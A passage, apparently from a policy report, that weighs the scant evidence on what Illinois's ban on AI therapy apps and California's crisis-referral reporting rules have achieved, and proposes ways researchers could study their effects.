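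There is almost no evidence yet of what the state laws have achieved. Illinois relies on complaints to find violations, and no fine seems to have become public. California's first company reports will count referrals made in 2026, but they will not show whether anyone called the number they were given. A high count could mean good detection, many distressed users or many false alarms.

Researchers could learn more by comparing Illinois with neighbouring states before and after August 2025. They could ask people who had used a therapy app whether they moved to a general assistant, found a therapist or gave up looking for help. They would learn much less from suicide rates, because too few people used therapy apps for the ban to change those rates noticeably.
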